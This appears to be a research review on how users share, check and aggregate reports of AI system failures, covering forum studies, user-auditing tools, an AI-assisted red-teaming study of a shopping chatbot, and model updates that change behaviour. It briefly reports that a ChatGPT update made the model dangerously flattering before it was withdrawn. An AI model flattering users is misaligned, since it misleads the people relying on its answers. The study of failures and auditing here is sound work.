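Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, examined how often members of online creative communities discuss the limits of AI systems. They collected 122,506 conversations about AI posted on 80 Reddit forums between April 2022 and February 2025. They read a sample of 900, of which 810 were relevant.

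In that sample, 372 conversations (46.0%) were about getting tools to work, and 125 (15.4%) were about what AI can and can't do. The second group breaks down as follows.

| Subject | Conversations | Share of the 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | 46 | 36.8% |
| How the models work | 30 | 24.0% |
| Tests | 26 | 20.8% |
| Strengths | 23 | 18.4% |

People posted about limitations twice as often as about strengths. They ran 19 of the 26 tests out of curiosity, for example by asking ChatGPT what it would like to be called. Only seven tests, less than 1% of the sample, checked whether a model could do a particular task, such as writing music in guitar notation.

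The 15.4% figure probably overstates how common such conversations are, because the researchers took equal numbers from six broad themes, which gave extra weight to rare themes. When they used an LLM to label the whole collection, the share was about 4–7% for most of the period, though the LLM had matched the human labels only 81% of the time.

But the category leaves out some useful exchanges. In another 64 conversations in the sample, people asked whether a tool could do a certain job, and Liu and colleagues counted these as requests for help. One person wrote that most tools for enhancing faces work well when the subject looks straight ahead but poorly when the face is turned, and asked for one without that problem. The question contains a failure heuristic that any reader could use. Adding these 64 would raise the category's share of the sample from 15.4% to 23.3%.

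The number of conversations about capabilities rose sharply around major events. It went from 17 in October 2022 to 285 in December, just after the release of ChatGPT, and was still 291 in February. It fell by more than 65% between April and June 2023, during protests over Reddit's new charges for access to its data, and rose again from 76 in July 2024 to 230 in December. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the events caused every change, but the timing suggests that people share most when a system is new, so someone who arrives later may mostly find advice about an older version.

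Some communities have found ways to get better reports. On some subreddits, an automatic reply asks anyone who posts a ChatGPT screenshot for the prompt or a link to the conversation. The subreddit for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, sorts posts into questions, workflows and tutorials. Both practices reduce obstacles that the programmers described in 2022.

### Whether sharing improves calibration

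There is good reason to think that online communities help users learn when an AI system works and when it fails. A forum can show people failures they would rarely meet alone and successes they might not have thought to look for. It can correct people who gave up on a tool after a few bad experiences, and also people who have never seen it fail. Members can also repeat each other's tests, which makes them less likely to mistake a lucky result for a pattern.

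Research on groups offers some indirect support. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with an algorithm in child protection, cites earlier work in which groups with AI support made better and fairer decisions than individuals. The experiment itself couldn't compare groups with individuals. Such groups also discuss one case together, whereas forum readers have to apply strangers' advice to their own cases.

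No study appears to have measured how well calibrated users are before and after they read or join an online community. The research on communities relies on interviews and posts, which can show what people share and what they believe they have learned. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) found that information about an AI's decisions for other people had small effects on trust, but didn't measure whether the changes in trust were justified.

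The closest experimental evidence is about opinions on particular outputs. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's verdict on each review, and the AI was right on 15 of them. Three of the four groups also saw another person's verdict on each review, which agreed with the AI's about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

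Second opinions made people less likely to follow the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right, and overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Overreliance fell by more than underreliance rose, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so even a small rise in underreliance added a substantial number of errors.

The quality of the second opinions helps explain the result. Each review had only two possible verdicts, so a person who disagreed with the AI was right only when the AI was wrong, which happened on five of the 20 reviews. People who agreed with the AI on just six reviews could have been right on at most 11, which made their disagreement a poor guide to the AI's errors.

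The participants may also have depended on the verdicts more than most users would. The median participant spent 176 seconds on the whole task, and each review had about 290 words, so most people can't have read the reviews properly.

In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues found no difference between attributing the second opinions to people and attributing them to another AI. In a third, with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI relatively often. This result is less secure than the main findings because it compares people who chose to ask with similar people in the control group. Still, it suggests that looking up a doubtful answer may work better than seeing everyone's opinion on every answer.

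### How informal sharing distorts the picture

People choose what to post, so a forum is a poor guide to how often a system fails. Suppose a tool fails on 5% of 100,000 tasks, and its users post about one failure in 50 and one success in 1,000. The forum will receive 100 posts about failures and 95 about successes. A reader who took the posts as typical would think the tool fails about half the time. Correcting this requires knowing how often people used the tool, which forums don't record.

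Posts about AI are more often negative than positive. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits about AI systems, from October 2022 to December 2025. They classified the attitude of posts that mentioned a single model towards that model, and found 38% negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. But many complaints have nothing to do with errors. After the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, the negative share rose by 16 percentage points. People praised its engineering but complained about censorship, access and reliability.

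The mix of failures people share can also mislead. A ridiculous mistake makes a better post than a slightly wrong figure in a spreadsheet, though the wrong figure may be more common and do more harm. One Reddit user in the study by Liu and colleagues asked for simple prompts that GPT-4 fails on, to use in a blog article. Readers may also overreact to such posts, since the parents in Dreyfuss and Raux's study lost more trust after unreasonable mistakes than after reasonable ones. Striking failures plausibly spread further than typical ones, but this is unproven because Rahimzadeh and colleagues measured what people post, not how far each post spreads.

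A complaint also depends on what the writer expected. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. All the votes were on models that did not change. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the better model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed level. A forum post that calls a tool bad or worse than it used to be may therefore reflect the writer's rising standards. A comparison of two tools on the same task is more likely to remain valid.

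Missing setup details are a problem even for people who try to be exact. According to *When Models Meet Users* (2026), people on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, often get results noticeably different from the published ones, even with the recommended settings. If that happens with official instructions, a reader who can't reproduce a casual post has learned little about whether it was true.

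Votes measure approval, and anyone can vote for an answer without running the code. Some of the programmers in the 2022 interviews still took a high vote count as a sign that many people had checked the code, but one participant said that two or three comments from security specialists could matter more than a thousand votes.

People may also go along with others to avoid conflict. *Better Together?* (2024), a study of people discussing whether to use an AI system in public services, describes a group that changed its verdict without any new evidence. One member gave way, saying, "My daughter would say I shouldn't think so negatively, especially with AI," and another followed.

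Even an accurate report may not apply to the reader. Suppose a coding tool fails on 2% of web development tasks and 30% of tasks in programming small devices. If nine in ten members of a forum are web developers, the rest program small devices, and all have similar workloads, the forum's overall failure rate will be 4.8%. A device programmer who relies on that figure will see about six times as many failures as expected. Such differences might explain some of the contradictory accounts of AI tools. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) notes that some people say coding agents didn't work well for them, while a quarter of professional developers use agents at least weekly.

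### What users of coding agents share

Programmers have far more to describe now than in 2022, because a coding agent may take many steps before anyone looks at the result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that some of these steps, such as reading secret information, may never appear in the finished code. A usable failure report therefore needs to include the agent's steps as well as the prompt and the result.

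Setups also vary more. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents. Together, the developers used 13 different combinations of agents and supporting software, not counting any instructions they had written themselves. Advice that works for one combination may fail for another.

Park and colleagues also analysed discussions among developers on Reddit. Many of the practices they described turn knowledge of an agent's failures into something the computer can use. One developer kept a file called MISTAKES.md, in which the agent had to record every mistake it made. Another, tired of writing the same comments on the agent's code, built a program to check for those problems automatically. A third had models from different companies review each other's work, reasoning that each has its own blind spots.

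Some developers preferred hooks, small programs that run automatically at a set point in the agent's work. One explained that an agent may ignore written guidance when it has a lot of other text to process, but "a hook is code; it fires every time". For example, a hook can run the relevant test after every edit and immediately report any failure to the agent.

These methods avoid one of the main weaknesses of failure heuristics, that users must remember them at the right moment. They are also easy to pass on, because another developer can copy a hook or a file of instructions. But a rule that suits one project may be useless or harmful in another, and developers can copy it without understanding why it was there. Park and colleagues did not test whether any of the practices reduce errors, and suggest that future studies should.

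Many agents also work in public software projects, which automatically record the changes they propose and whether developers accept, reject or correct them. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) argues that these records reveal successes and failures that used to stay in private chats. The records include ordinary results that nobody would post on a forum, so they should be less biased towards striking failures. They still leave out private projects and attempts that developers abandoned before making them public.

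## Tools that collect and check users' reports of failures

Users can post thousands of accounts of an AI system's mistakes on a forum, but nobody there is responsible for checking them or working out what they have in common. Researchers have built or proposed several tools for this. Many of them organise user auditing, in which ordinary users test a system and report the problems they find.

Combining reports matters more for AI than for conventional software. As Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) explain in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, a single bug report can be enough for a programmer to find and fix faulty code. An AI model has no faulty line of code to fix, so developers need many examples to tell a pattern from a one-off error. Their tool, Deblinder, groups similar reports. A developer who suspects a pattern can look for similar cases,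 or edit a picture and see whether the model's answer changes. Ten AI practitioners tried it on a model that detects glasses in photographs and found consistent failures. Collecting more training pictures of the kinds the model got wrong improved it.

### WeAudit's two loops

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a website where users test an image generator together. Their work consists of six activities in two loops. In the Investigate loop, users explore prompts and inspect the results, and in the Deliberate loop they discuss and verify what they found. Reflecting and reporting connect the loops, and a discussion may send someone back to try a new prompt.

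1. **Explore.** The student asked for pictures of "Pakistani people".
2. **Inspect.** The pictures seemed fine until the student put them beside pictures of "Indian people" and saw that their quality was much worse.
3. **Reflect.** The student thought about who might be affected and decided that the difference was unfair to people from Pakistan, like themselves.
4. **Report.** A form asks what the user saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed. Users can tick a box if the finding concerns their own identity.
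5. **Discuss.** The report appears on a forum, where others can add evidence or disagree.
6. **Verify.** Other people judge whether the report is clear and whether they understand why its author finds the pictures harmful.

Deng and colleagues tried the website with 45 students at an American university, who tested an old image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, for 40 minutes. The students could then comment on each other's findings for three weeks. They submitted 164 reports, and 17 students wrote 62 comments. Seventy-four percent of the reports compared the results of different prompts, which suggests that the side-by-side view helped people notice problems. The study had no group without that view, so it couldn't measure how much the view helped.

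Many of the reports covered similar problems. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups, even though the website showed students which topics others had neglected. Students who looked at more of the worked examples found problems at a higher rate, but they often submitted close variations of those examples.

Ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI products then reviewed the results. They said the reports helped them understand how users perceived harm, and several particularly valued the explanations of why an output was harmful and to whom. Some also wanted users to rate how severe each problem was. Several thought that comments expressing surprise would help them decide what to fix first, and one said such comments showed how people would react if someone posted the pictures on Twitter. A company that followed this advice might fix embarrassing failures before common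 ones. The practitioners didn't work on the system in the reports, so the study doesn't show whether such reports lead to repairs.

The researchers recruited 84 crowdworkers to verify the reports. On average, 80% of those who read a report could understand why its author found the output harmful. This tests how clear and reasonable a report is, but not whether the problem recurs, because the crowdworkers didn't have to run the prompts again.

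Running the prompts again matters because an image generator produces different pictures each time. Suppose a user compares six pictures from each of two prompts, and the generator shows a smiling person half the time for both. The two sets will still differ by three or more smiles about 15% of the time. Someone who makes five such comparisons has a 55% chance of seeing at least one gap that large, and the students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted.

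### Dividing the work between people and AI

User auditing has limits that a better reporting form can't remove. People can give a generative system practically any input, so a fixed group of testers can't keep up. Many organisations lack the expertise and time for thorough testing, and inventing harmful requests can be distressing. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) mainly address scale. They adapt WeAudit's activities and decide how much an AI should do in each.

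| Activity | Division of work |
|---|---|
| Explore | AI suggests test messages, and a person uses, edits or ignores them |
| Inspect | A person reads the replies and decides what to try next |
| Reflect | AI flags possible failures, and a person confirms or dismisses them |
| Report | AI drafts the report, and a person edits and submits it |
| Synthesise | AI groups the finished reports |
| Review | Staff responsible for the system decide which findings matter |

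In February 2026, 71 students used this workflow to look for failures in a shopping chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5. Each student had 12 minutes with the AI's help and 12 without it. With help, the average share of attempts that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%.

Part of that rise may come from how the students judged the chatbot's replies. Students decided for themselves whether an attempt had succeeded, and they saw an AI's opinion first only when they had help. The AI flagged 275 of the 310 attempts made with help, while the students counted 51 as successes, and some complained that it flagged harmless replies. Students submitted 150 of 160 reports exactly as the AI had drafted them. Park, Barreto and colleagues suggest that in future studies experts could judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

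The AI helper raised the average number of kinds of attack each student tried from 2.5 to 3.3. As a group, the students had already tried every kind without help, but the AI increased the median number of students who tried each kind from 10 to 21.5. Having more students try each kind makes it easier to tell a real weakness from a chance result, though the benefit is smaller if many of them were following similar suggestions. Six students said that the suggestions had shaped or narrowed their own ideas. The helper also ran on the same family of models as the chatbot, so it may have had the same blind spots.

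Four practitioners then examined the combined results on a dashboard that shows failed attempts as well as successful ones. They wanted to know what the students had tested and whether the AI's attack methods were up to date. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix.

### Whose judgement a tool records

For a small number of WeAudit's reports, every member of the research team understood the harm, but most of the crowdworkers who verified the report did not. Deng and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote these reports belonged to groups with few members among the crowdworkers. A majority vote may therefore discard findings that only a few people can recognise.

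*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports on four workshops held in March 2025 with 22 public school educators on the Hawaiian island of O'ahu. The educators discussed AI failures they had met and sketched tools for catching them. Hawai'i requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. One educator had asked ChatGPT to organise traditional stories for the school year and found that it had confused two stories about the demigod Maui.

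The educators didn't always agree on what counted as a failure. When the researchers showed them an AI-generated maths puzzle for children in Honolulu about picking pineapples, some found it shallow or offensive, because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai'i, while others saw no bias. Participants in one workshop could not have reported that an AI had drawn an 'ohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp, incorrectly, because they had never heard of the stamp.

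For cultural knowledge, a link to a source would not have been enough for some participants. A proverb can have several interpretations, and one educator said that to trust an interpretation, you have to know who the author's teacher was. Participants therefore proposed a tool that traces the genealogy of a source through its author, the author's teacher, and so on.

Zhao and colleagues combined the workshop ideas into a design for a browser extension. A teacher who doubts an AI's answer can look up its sources and search a shared database for similar problems that colleagues have reported. If still unsure, the teacher can flag the answer for a more experienced member of the community to judge. The database stays under local control because some participants feared that outsiders would misuse their material. Participants disagreed about who should run it. Some preferred state education officials,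 others wanted no government involvement, and others thought each school should decide. The extension is only a design, so nobody has tested whether it would help teachers catch mistakes.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, set out a general framework for learning from users' reports, which they first proposed in 2025. It involves a particular AI system, the people it affects, and an administrator who collects their reports. The administrator may be the system's developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a charity. The framework has three components:

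- **Individual reporting.** People describe specific experiences with the system.
- **Aggregation for evaluation.** The administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves.
- **Action that depends on the evaluation.** Certain patterns in the reports lead the administrator to do something, such as investigate further or warn people.

VAERS, the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines, already works like this. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, because people also develop the condition for other reasons. The evidence is stronger when such reports are unusually frequent. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation. In later analysis of VAERS reports, the risk appeared to be limited to younger men, so a general warning would have misled most other people.

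AI incident lists typically collect news events about any AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews one such list, which contains more than 750 incidents in which AI was implicated in harm. One entry is about police in New Orleans using facial-recognition software that the city had banned. This is a case of misuse, and it doesn't help a user learn when the software identifies people correctly. Counting such entries can show roughly how often different kinds of harm make the news, but not how often one system fails at one kind of task.

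Reports about a single system also need to be examined together for patterns. The US agency that handles complaints about financial companies passes each complaint to the company, which must respond. This process gets customers individual answers but isn't designed to find patterns, though academics have found some in the same data. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public reporting scheme for AI in mainstream use that met their full definition.

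### Why the number of reports can mislead

Suppose that people use a chatbot for two tasks, A and B, and post about 5% of the failures they meet.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Times done | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 20% |
| Failures | 1,000 | 200 |
| Posts about failures | 50 | 10 |
| Posts per 1,000 uses | 0.5 | 10 |

A has more posts and more failures in total, and the total may be what the developer cares about. But a user about to do one of these tasks needs to know the risk per use, which is 20 times higher for B. Only the last row of the table shows this risk, and calculating it requires knowing how often people do each task.

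Even usage counts are not enough if people report some failures more readily than others. If users had posted about every failure on task B, its ten posts would mean only ten failures in 1,000 uses, the same 1% rate as A. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show how much an administrator can conclude despite this uncertainty. They developed the method to find groups of people whom a system harms unusually often, but the same reasoning works for tasks. Let

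β = a task's share of all reports ÷ its share of all uses.

Suppose the task plausibly gets at most b times as many reports per failure as the average for all tasks. Then its failure rate is at least β/b times the average.

Task B accounts for 10 of 60 posts (16.7%) but only 1,000 of 101,000 uses (1.0%), so β, the ratio of these shares, is about 16.8. If people report all failures equally readily (b = 1), B fails about 16.8 times as often as the average use. If they report B's failures at up to twice the average rate, B still fails at least 8.4 times as often. For B to fail no more often than average, people would have to report its failures at nearly 17 times the average rate.

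Users can differ greatly in how much feedback they send. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied feedback on software that writes notes of medical appointments. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors in an American hospital system used one such product in 50,123 appointments. They sent written feedback on 467 of the appointments, or 0.93%. Of the doctors, 415 sent none, while one sent 151 comments, almost a third of the total.

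Missing details in sleep medicine made up 17.2% of the comments related to safety, nearly as large a share as mistakes about medication (18.5%). But most of the sleep comments apparently came from a single specialist who sent a lot of feedback, and colleagues in other fields may have corrected similar omissions without reporting them. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the software is especially bad at sleep medicine. Dai, Huang and colleagues tried a simple adjustment for very active doctors, but it didn't work. They treat the comments as signs that problems exist, not as measures of how common they are. A hospital could estimate that by checking a random sample of notes, including those nobody complained about.

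### What a report needs to support a failure heuristic

Users can rely on another user's complaint as a rule only if they can tell when the rule applies and how often it is right. For that, they need five kinds of information.

A useful failure report includes the exact input and details of the setup, such as the model version and settings. Programmers interviewed in 2022 also wanted these details in posts about AI tools. The setup sometimes causes the failure. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines 705 user-reported failures in LLMs with freely available weights and traces the main reliability problems to configuration, deployment and the surrounding software, not to flaws in the models. A user who blamed the model for such a failure would give others a false rule about when the model fails.

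Repeated attempts show whether a failure happened by chance. Recording successes is just as important, because 12 failures could come from 15 attempts or from 600. The ratio of failures to successes would be 4.0 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, so the same 12 complaints could justify a firm warning or none.

The last requirement is independent confirmation, ideally by someone who uses their own inputs and hasn't seen the first person's verdict. The students in the shopping study read the AI's findings before confirming them. They chose the same failure category as the AI in 96% of the cases it had flagged, but they might not have done so without seeing its findings.

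Neither of the two auditing tools that researchers tested with students meets all five requirements.

| | WeAudit | Shopping chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | Prompts and pictures | Full conversation |
| Model version | One version throughout the study | One chatbot; the researchers recommend recording versions |
| Repeats | The form doesn't ask for them | Practitioners wanted to replay attacks |
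| Successes | Users report only what they find harmful | The dashboard shows attacks that failed |
| Independent confirmation | Crowdworkers judge the report but don't repeat the test | A person confirms the AI's verdict after seeing it |

The requirements can conflict with privacy. The exact input for a medical note is a conversation with a patient, and some of the teachers in Hawai'i didn't want to put their own materials online. A group may have to keep the original inputs to itself and publish only the rule, with how many times members tested it and how many times it held.

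### Getting findings back to other users

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that anyone setting up a reporting system has to decide who receives the results. Deblinder, WeAudit and the shopping study's dashboard are built mainly to inform developers or others responsible for the AI system. This works well when they can fix the problem quickly. In April 2025, for example, users complained online that an update had made ChatGPT dangerously flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. But Dai, Raji and colleagues note that those complaints spread partly because the problem affected many people and was easy to illustrate with funny or shocking examples. A failure that affects only a few users may go unfixed for much longer, and meanwhile each of them has to discover it alone.

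Users who audit AI systems also tend to look for harm, such as stereotypes, more than for ordinary mistakes, but some reports of harm contain a useful failure heuristic. If the student's finding about Pakistan held up in repeated tests, anyone illustrating a book about the country would know to inspect the pictures more carefully. Other users can read such reports on WeAudit's forum, but the form has no question about what rule they could apply or how often it holds.

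The parts of a better system already exist separately. Deblinder finds patterns in users' reports, and two of its designers, Cabrera and Hong, later helped test the behaviour descriptions that warn users about a system's weaknesses. Those warnings covered weaknesses the researchers had simulated, not ones that users had reported.

The proposed database in Hawai'i would come closest to giving findings directly to users, because a teacher could search it before deciding whether to use a lesson plan. Zhao and colleagues found that participants wanted help with their own decisions, including whether to use AI at all, and rarely talked about influencing AI companies.

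A hospital could do something similar for its doctors. Dai, Raji and colleagues list guidelines for clinicians as one possible response to feedback on software for medical notes. In their example, the feedback shows that the software tends to make errors when a patient has to take medicine on a schedule. A hospital knows how many notes the software writes and could compare the drafts with the versions doctors approve, so it wouldn't have to depend on the few who send comments. Edits are imperfect evidence too, since doctors change some notes only for style and overlook some errors.

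Suppose the hospital has experts check 400 randomly chosen notes. They find serious errors in 16 of the 40 notes that involve a medication schedule and in 18 of the other 360. A guideline to check every schedule would direct doctors to 16 of the 34 notes with serious errors, or 47%, and would require extra care with only one note in ten. The published study of doctors' feedback identifies kinds of error that such a guideline might cover, but it doesn't test whether doctors catch more mistakes when they're given a guideline.

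## What happens to users' rules when the system changes

A hospital that tells its doctors to check every medication schedule is relying on a test of one version of the software. If the next version handles schedules well but makes more mistakes elsewhere, doctors who follow the rule will focus on the wrong part of the note.

Bansal and colleagues illustrate such an update by continuing their story of the doctor who trusts an AI system's predictions about elderly patients. The developer replaces the 95% accurate model with one that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. Suppose the new model makes two errors per 100 patients, both among the 60 who are elderly. The doctor still accepts all 60 of those predictions, so she now makes two mistakes where she used to make none. She also keeps scrutinising the predictions for the other 40 patients, although they are now all correct.

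### Compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both the old and the new model get right ÷ cases that the old model got right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 90, but the new one fails on 8 of the 80 that the old one got right. The score is 72/80, or 0.9. The new model is also right on 18 of the 20 cases that the old one got wrong, so its success rate is 90% in both groups. Despite the high score, the new model is no more likely to be right on a case the old one got right than on any other.

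In the assembly-line game, users earn 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lose 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and earn nothing for computing. These payoffs show how this update affects different users.

| What the player does on 100 cases | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | $0 | $2.00 |
| Follows a perfect rule for the old model | $3.20 | $1.60 |
| Follows a perfect rule for the new model | | $3.60 |

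The update helps players who never learned anything about the old model, but it halves the earnings of those who knew it perfectly. Until they learn the new pattern, these experts would do better to ignore their old rule and accept everything.

An update's new errors do no harm on cases that a user always checks. Bansal and colleagues therefore call an update locally compatible if it introduces no errors on cases where a particular user trusts the system and the old model was right. A globally compatible update introduces no new errors, so it is safe for every user, but this is hard to achieve.

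### The experiment on updates

To see how people cope with an update, the researchers had players label 150 objects with Marvin, the game's AI system. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 objects and 85% after that. For one group, Marvin's errors stayed within the same category of objects. For a second, the category narrowed, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. For a third, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right.

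Players did better after the compatible update. After the incompatible one, they did worse than players whose Marvin never improved, because they had to learn a new pattern. Their performance later stabilised, so the disruption was greatest just after the update.

The payoffs help explain why the update's harm outweighed its benefit. A player who always knew when to trust Marvin would average 3.2 cents per object at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Accepting one wrong label costs 16 cents. With a smaller penalty or a longer game, the same update could have left players better off.

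### Training a model to avoid new errors

Improving a model doesn't automatically make it compatible with the earlier version. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data about reoffending, credit and deaths in hospital. Every model improved with more data, but compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

The lowest compatibility score, 0.40, came from a simple model that predicted hospital deaths. It was wrong on 60% of the cases its predecessor got right. The researchers measured its improvement by how well it ranked patients by risk, and a better ranking doesn't guarantee more correct predictions. At that compatibility score, a new model can be more accurate than the old one only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time.

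Ordinary training takes no account of which errors the previous model made. The researchers' alternative adds a penalty for new ones:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on the cases the old model got right)

If λ is 1, an error on one of those cases counts twice as much as an error on any other. Raising λ makes the new model more compatible but limits how much it can improve. On all three datasets, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of predictive performance, but high compatibility could reduce performance considerably more. Training the new model to imitate the old one worked less well because the old one was less accurate.

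These tests compared models, without users, on predictions that had one right answer per case. A chatbot's developer would first have to decide which of countless possible requests to count as past successes.

### How a failure heuristic expires

A better model can also make a warning pointless. The earlier heuristic described 60 tasks, of which the system got 30 wrong. If an update reduces those 30 errors to three, the error ratio falls from 1.0 to 3/57, or about 0.05, and 19 of every 20 warnings are false.

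Suppose the new model makes 40 errors in the full set of 1,000 tasks. A user who checks the 60 tasks the heuristic flags will find three errors, while checking 60 tasks at random would find two or three. The heuristic is now almost useless for deciding which tasks to check.

Users can notice that the system no longer fails at a kind of task only if they keep giving it such tasks. A few retries can cast doubt on a strong rule. If the system still failed half the time, it would succeed on five independent tasks in a row only 3% of the time. Showing that the system is now safe to use for these tasks takes many more tries, since a user would need 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%.

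Users' beliefs about what a system does well can also become outdated. This is more dangerous than an outdated warning, which wastes time, because users then accept wrong answers without checking them.

### Had GPT-4 forgotten prime numbers?

A dispute in 2023 shows how hard it can be to say what has changed in an AI system. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. On a test of whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Business Insider reported. Many people had already been saying that GPT-4 was getting worse, and some took the result as proof.

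A widely read reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The reply also describes a test on 500 composite numbers (those with smaller factors), chosen so that none had a factor below 30. The March version almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The March version often listed the possible factors without trying them.

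Chen and colleagues later added 500 randomly chosen composite numbers to their test.

| Correct answers from GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March version now seems to have had some real ability to recognise composite numbers, but much of it may have come from reading the last digit. About 67% of the composite numbers in the range tested are even or end in 5, which is close to the share of composites it recognised. In the paper's examples, it correctly rejected 16,450 as a prime because it is even and 9,175 because it is divisible by 5, but it wrongly concluded that 4,323 was not divisible by 3.

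This fits the reply's distinction between capability and behaviour. A chatbot acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then regularly adjust its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning, which can bring out or suppress those capabilities. A wrong answer shows how the model behaved with one prompt, but the model still has the capability if another prompt gets the right answer.

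The coding test in the same paper is a clearer example. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. GPT-4 had got better at writing these programs, although it had got worse at following the instruction to return only code. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, 70% of the June programs passed the tests, compared with 52% in March.

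A change in a system's behaviour can disrupt users as much as a loss of ability. In March, GPT-4 was right 98% of the time when it called one of the 1,000 numbers composite, so a user could reasonably have learned to trust that answer and check only the numbers it called prime. By June, its "composite" answers were right 51% of the time.

Advice about prompts also went out of date. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy on these questions from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made no real difference in June, when it usually answered without the steps. For GPT-3.5, the same advice did not help in March but raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points in June.

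The dispute showed that the prime-number test was poor evidence that GPT-4 had lost abilities, but it didn't show that GPT-4 had kept them all. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

### When users say a model has got worse

Users sometimes notice a real decline before the company does. In spring 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become careless and forgetful. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. The analysis found that from late February the agent read fewer files before editing.

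Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis had probably misread some of the data. He acknowledged that the company had lowered the default "effort" setting, which affects how long the model reasons, but denied that it had deliberately weakened the model. Nine days after Nolan's article, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

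| Change | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | One evaluation showed a 3% drop |

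The company said it never degrades its models on purpose. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints reflected real problems but that the models themselves had not caused them. Three years earlier, in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, Willison had thought it more likely that people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off.

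The three changes affected different users at different times, so users could give conflicting accounts that were all accurate. A rule to start a new session after a long break would have been good advice for 15 days. Anthropic's explanation may be incomplete, though, because Laurenzo's analysis dates the start of the decline to before the first change.

Other complaints remain unresolved. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, November 2026) reported a poll with more than 1,200 votes. Over 60% of respondents said that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months, and just under 20% said it hadn't. Readers chose whether to vote, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to. The article includes no repeated test and no response from Google. People can also become harder to please while a model stays the same, as the votes on Chatbot Arena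 showed.

### How long a rule may last

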